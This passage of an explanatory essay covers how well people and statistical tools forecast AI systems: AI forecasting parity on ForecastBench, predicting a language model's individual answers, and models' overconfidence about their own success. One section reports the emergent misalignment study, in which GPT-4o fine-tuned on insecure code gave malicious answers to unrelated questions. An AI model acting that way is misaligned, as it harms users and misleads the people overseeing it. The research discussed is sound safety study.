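Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so improving models are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. The institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions, and the adjustment becomes less certain as time passes. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range, and that earlier claims of parity were reversed as more results came in.

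In November 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater reported in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) that its system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, the system did slightly worse than the market price. Averaging its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone, so the forecasts contained some information that was missing from the price.

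Some of ForecastBench's questions also come with a market price, and submitting that price as the forecast is a strong strategy. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 human and AI entries and found none that clearly beat the price it had been given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest. Equal scores on these questions may therefore show only that neither people nor machines improve much on the market price.

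When AI overtakes the experts also depends on which systems count. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that the software these systems add to their underlying models is worth about nine months of progress in those models. Either delay is small compared with Silver's error, but large for a forecast of one year.

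AI may still be worse at conditional forecasts, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The institute tested this in about 2025 and found that models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers Alexander consulted in late 2026 thought AI had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test to check.

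## Predicting what a language model will answer

Benchmark forecasts are about how many questions a model will get right, but someone who wants to use the model for a particular job also needs to know which ones. Predicting that the model will get a question right is a choice forecast if the forecaster knows the right answer, because it amounts to naming the model's answer. Otherwise, it is more like a result forecast. A patient can expect a model to identify a rash correctly without knowing what the rash is, just as a club player can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing how.

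In chess, the forecaster usually knows which side is stronger. The grandmasters who tried to match AlphaZero's moves could assume in every position that its move was probably at least as good as theirs. But a language model can be stronger than its user on one question and weaker on the next. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and notes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

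Suppose a model answers 80% of a user's questions correctly. Someone who knows only this can forecast 80% every time, for a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). Suppose also that the model gets 95% right on three-quarters of the questions and only 35% right on the rest. Someone who can tell the two groups apart can forecast 95% for one and 35% for the other, for a score of 0.09. The model's average accuracy doesn't show which questions belong to which group.

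### A game about GPT-4

In August 2023 Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, an online game in which players predict how well the launch version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did on 28 tasks. The tasks include naming the capital of France, solving a crossword clue and finding the best move in noughts and crosses. For each task, players give the probability that GPT-4 got it right, and the game calculates their logarithmic score.

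Players averaged 2.0 bits per question, where lower is better, based on the average scores Carlini shows at the end of the game. Answering 50% every time would score 1 bit. On average, players did better than that on only two questions, one about the capital of France and one about an integral. Their worst average was 3.5 bits, on the question about drawing the word "hello" in text characters.

Players with these averages may still have known something about GPT-4. The most extreme forecasts seem to be 0.1% and 99.9%, and a player loses 10 bits when such a forecast is wrong. Players who always chose these extremes and were right 80% of the time would also average 2.0 bits.

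One player was 99.9% sure on 13 questions and right on ten of them. The other three account for 60% of the player's total loss, and without them the player would have beaten 50%. A second player never gave the actual outcome less than about a 10% chance, and had an average loss of 1.2 bits. The game labelled both players over-confident.

The questions may have been harder to forecast than ordinary ones. Carlini invites visitors to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so he may have chosen the original questions the same way. A forecaster who is well calibrated on ordinary questions can do badly on questions chosen to surprise people. The game also dates from 2023, and Carlini warns that newer models probably behave very differently.

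### Judging a model by its last answer

Most people judge a model by the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

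For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. When they did, the changes were predictable enough that BERT, a small language model the researchers trained on the answers, could tell a pair that changed people's minds from one that didn't 81% of the time. By BERT's predictions, a wrong answer was more likely to change someone's mind than a right one (46% versus 32%).

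This way of judging can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics. If the user then splits their questions equally among arithmetic and the two kinds of calculus, the second model gets a third of them wrong. The weaker model makes no mistakes if the user asks it only about arithmetic.

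To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. The score is higher when the estimates show confidence on questions the model gets right and doubt on those it gets wrong. The columns show how sure a user must be before relying on the model, and wrong answers count for more as that threshold rises.

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
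|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 fits people's expectations best at 50% and 90% but has the worst score at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

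The evidence for this reversal is weak. In the last column, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. That doubt was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. Each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the one-point gap may be chance. More strikingly, people gave each of the eight models an average chance of about 61% or 62% of being right on the questions it got wrong.

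People may also trust a model's answer too much after seeing it. In a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' output (UC Irvine, 2025). Adding phrases that expressed uncertainty helped them judge its accuracy better.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

People often judge how hard a question will be for a model by how hard it would be for a person. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions people find easy are indeed easier for models. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not create a range of easy questions on which they made no mistakes.

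Human difficulty can therefore help a forecaster rank questions, but it doesn't justify near-certainty about the easy ones. Suppose a model gets 5% of easy questions wrong. Someone who gives each a 99.9% chance of a correct answer will have an average log loss of 0.50 bits, while someone who gives each 95% will average 0.29. Both predict a correct answer to each question, so the gap comes entirely from their confidence.

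Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the larger models also tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert says that people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers.

The models in the main study are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were hand-picked, so they can show that the faults still existed but not how common they were, and even these newer models date from 2024.

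Human judgement looks better in a more recent study. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models and human experts to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts also rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts rated as easier and more feasible, while the models' confidence and their own ratings of the questions were a poor guide to their accuracy. The experts' ratings would therefore have helped someone forecast a particular model's answers, although the experts were not trying to do this themselves.

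Seeing a model fail on easy tasks may not change how people use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), some participants used a tool that made its mistakes on easier tasks, and others used one that made them on harder tasks. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they relied on the tool, though there was some evidence that they differed in how well they expected it to perform. The study suggests that it matters whether the tool's strengths match what the user expected and how certain the user is about where those strengths lie.

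### Predicting success from the question

A statistical predictor can learn from thousands of a model's past answers, far more than a person would normally read. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, the best-known recent system. ADeLe rates the knowledge and kinds of thinking each question requires on 18 scales, from 0 (negligible demand) to "5+". According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

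A second program, called an assessor, uses the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Suppose a model usually succeeds on questions that need a lot of knowledge but fails on those that need many steps of reasoning. The assessor can then predict that it will fail on a new question that requires many steps, even on a subject it usually handles well. ADeLe's developers report high predictive power on unseen questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. The assessor predicts only whether the model will answer correctly, not which wrong answer it will give.

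*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a language model trained on past results to predict whether a named model will answer a question correctly. In one version, the predictor is given only the question and the model's name, so it has to forecast the result. In another, it is also given the model's answer, which makes its task closer to grading.

Success on one task can still be a poor guide to success on another. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models that estimated the probability of facts about individual cases in a dataset. A model's performance varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset, so a model that predicted several facts about a group of people well might predict another badly. The model's own estimate of how well it would do at a task was also unreliable. These findings are consistent with the ADeLe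 result, because ADeLe rates individual questions instead of assuming that a model is good or bad at a whole subject.

Success rates are easier to predict than single answers. A forecaster can get an agent's success rate right without knowing which tasks it will fail. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given descriptions and results of other agents. The estimates had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. One model without extended reasoning did worse on one benchmark, where its estimates were off by 10.8 points on average.

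Carlini's players did not get to study thousands of GPT-4's answers first, so this comparison doesn't show that people are worse forecasters than statistical predictors. A fair test would give people and predictors the same past answers, then test them on the same new questions. The predictors also depend partly on human ideas about what makes a question hard, since ADeLe's scales are meant to be meaningful to people. The predictors' advantage may come mostly from applying those ideas consistently, as with the simple formulas that often beat Kahneman and Klein's experts.

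### A result that researchers did not expect

AI researchers also have to predict how training will change a model's behaviour. The best-known recent surprise is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in many other ways. Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, described an experiment that showed this in an interview with Filan (2025).

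His team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a small amount of extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis. It gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on a smaller set selected because it showed the effect more strongly. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of samples. Fine-tuning on secure code had little or no such effect.

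Evans told Filan that before releasing the results, the team surveyed AI and safety researchers, who "really did not predict this kind of thing". He called it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (*Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*) and said the team had not told participants that the result was surprising. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, cites the survey as evidence that experts found the result highly unexpected.

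Evans described the survey without giving the number of respondents or their probabilities, so it is evidence that they were surprised but can't show how badly calibrated they were. Researchers also have most reason to survey their colleagues about a result that has already surprised them. This can make experts look worse at forecasting than they are, as can retelling famous failed forecasts.

Evans's team found the effect by accident while testing whether models could describe their own habits. Discovering it required no new theory, and Evans thinks the original GPT-4 might already have shown it. Like the biologists who underestimated AI's laboratory skills, the researchers lacked the result of a test that someone could already have run.

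Emergent misalignment would have been hard to foresee by extending a trend. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews six studies of it, and three found that it set in abruptly during training.

A statistical method can now predict part of the pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. But they already knew that the effect existed and which questions to ask, while researchers in 2024 would first have had to think of looking for it.

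### Better than people, or unlike them

Many of these errors don't depend on the model being better than the forecaster. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted GPT-4o's choices in economic problems, such as how much risk to take. Their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, and they seem to have expected it to choose as a person would. These choices depend largely on preferences, so people could misjudge GPT-4o even if it wasn't better than them at anything. Researchers' surprise at emergent misalignment didn't depend on GPT-4o being more skilled than they were either.

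People don't always treat a model as if it were human. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI to speed up 18 tasks and help from another person to speed up five. AI significantly sped up three. On average, they expected AI to save 68.5 seconds, but it saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones, such as explaining how to boil an egg. They misjudged how much AI would help even on the easy tasks, which they knew how to do themselves.

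People may also miss useful clues because a model is unfamiliar to them. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the researcher Danny Oppenheimer notes that a frown or a slow reply can show that a person is unsure, and that an AI gives fewer such signs.

Language models also misjudge their own abilities, so forecasters' errors can't all come from being unlike the model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 coding tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although Anthropic's newer Claude models tended to do so less.

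*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) reported the same problem in research mathematics. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. After an audit removed 13, it tried the other 87 and was highly overconfident. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved, so its forecasts were somewhat informative.

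Another experiment that Evans described to Filan suggests that models lack practice at predicting themselves. His team asked models to predict, for example, whether they would continue a random series of digits with an odd or an even number. The models were very bad at this until the team fine-tuned them on records of their own answers. The team then trained a second model on the first model's records to see whether it could predict the first model equally well. Judging by the team's paper, *Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection*, being the same system seems to help, but only after training.

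On this evidence, people's errors have more to do with how the model differs from them and how little feedback they have had than with the model's superiority. A direct test would compare forecasts about AI systems with forecasts about equally accurate people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* cites Vafa and colleagues as showing that people generalise well about other people and badly about language models. But their main survey covered only language models, so it can't establish this difference.

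*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) asked people to estimate the score of either another participant or an AI agent with almost the same accuracy. On art questions, for example, the human scored 75.4% and the AI 77.1%, and on mathematics questions they scored 90% and 89.6%. Matching scores this way isn't enough to test forecasts of single answers, because a person and an AI with the same score can make mistakes on different questions.

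The decisive experiment would use four agents: a person about as accurate as the forecasters, a much more accurate person, and an AI as accurate as each of them. Forecasters would see the same number of past answers from each agent and give the probability that it answers each question correctly. Their scores would measure improvement over always stating that agent's average accuracy, because an agent that is nearly always right is easier to forecast. If the forecasters did worse on the AIs than on the equally accurate people, the cause would be that AIs are unlike people. If they did worse on both the more accurate person and the more accurate AI, the cause would be that those agents outperform the forecasters. Repeating the test with feedback after every question would show how much of either difference disappears with practice.
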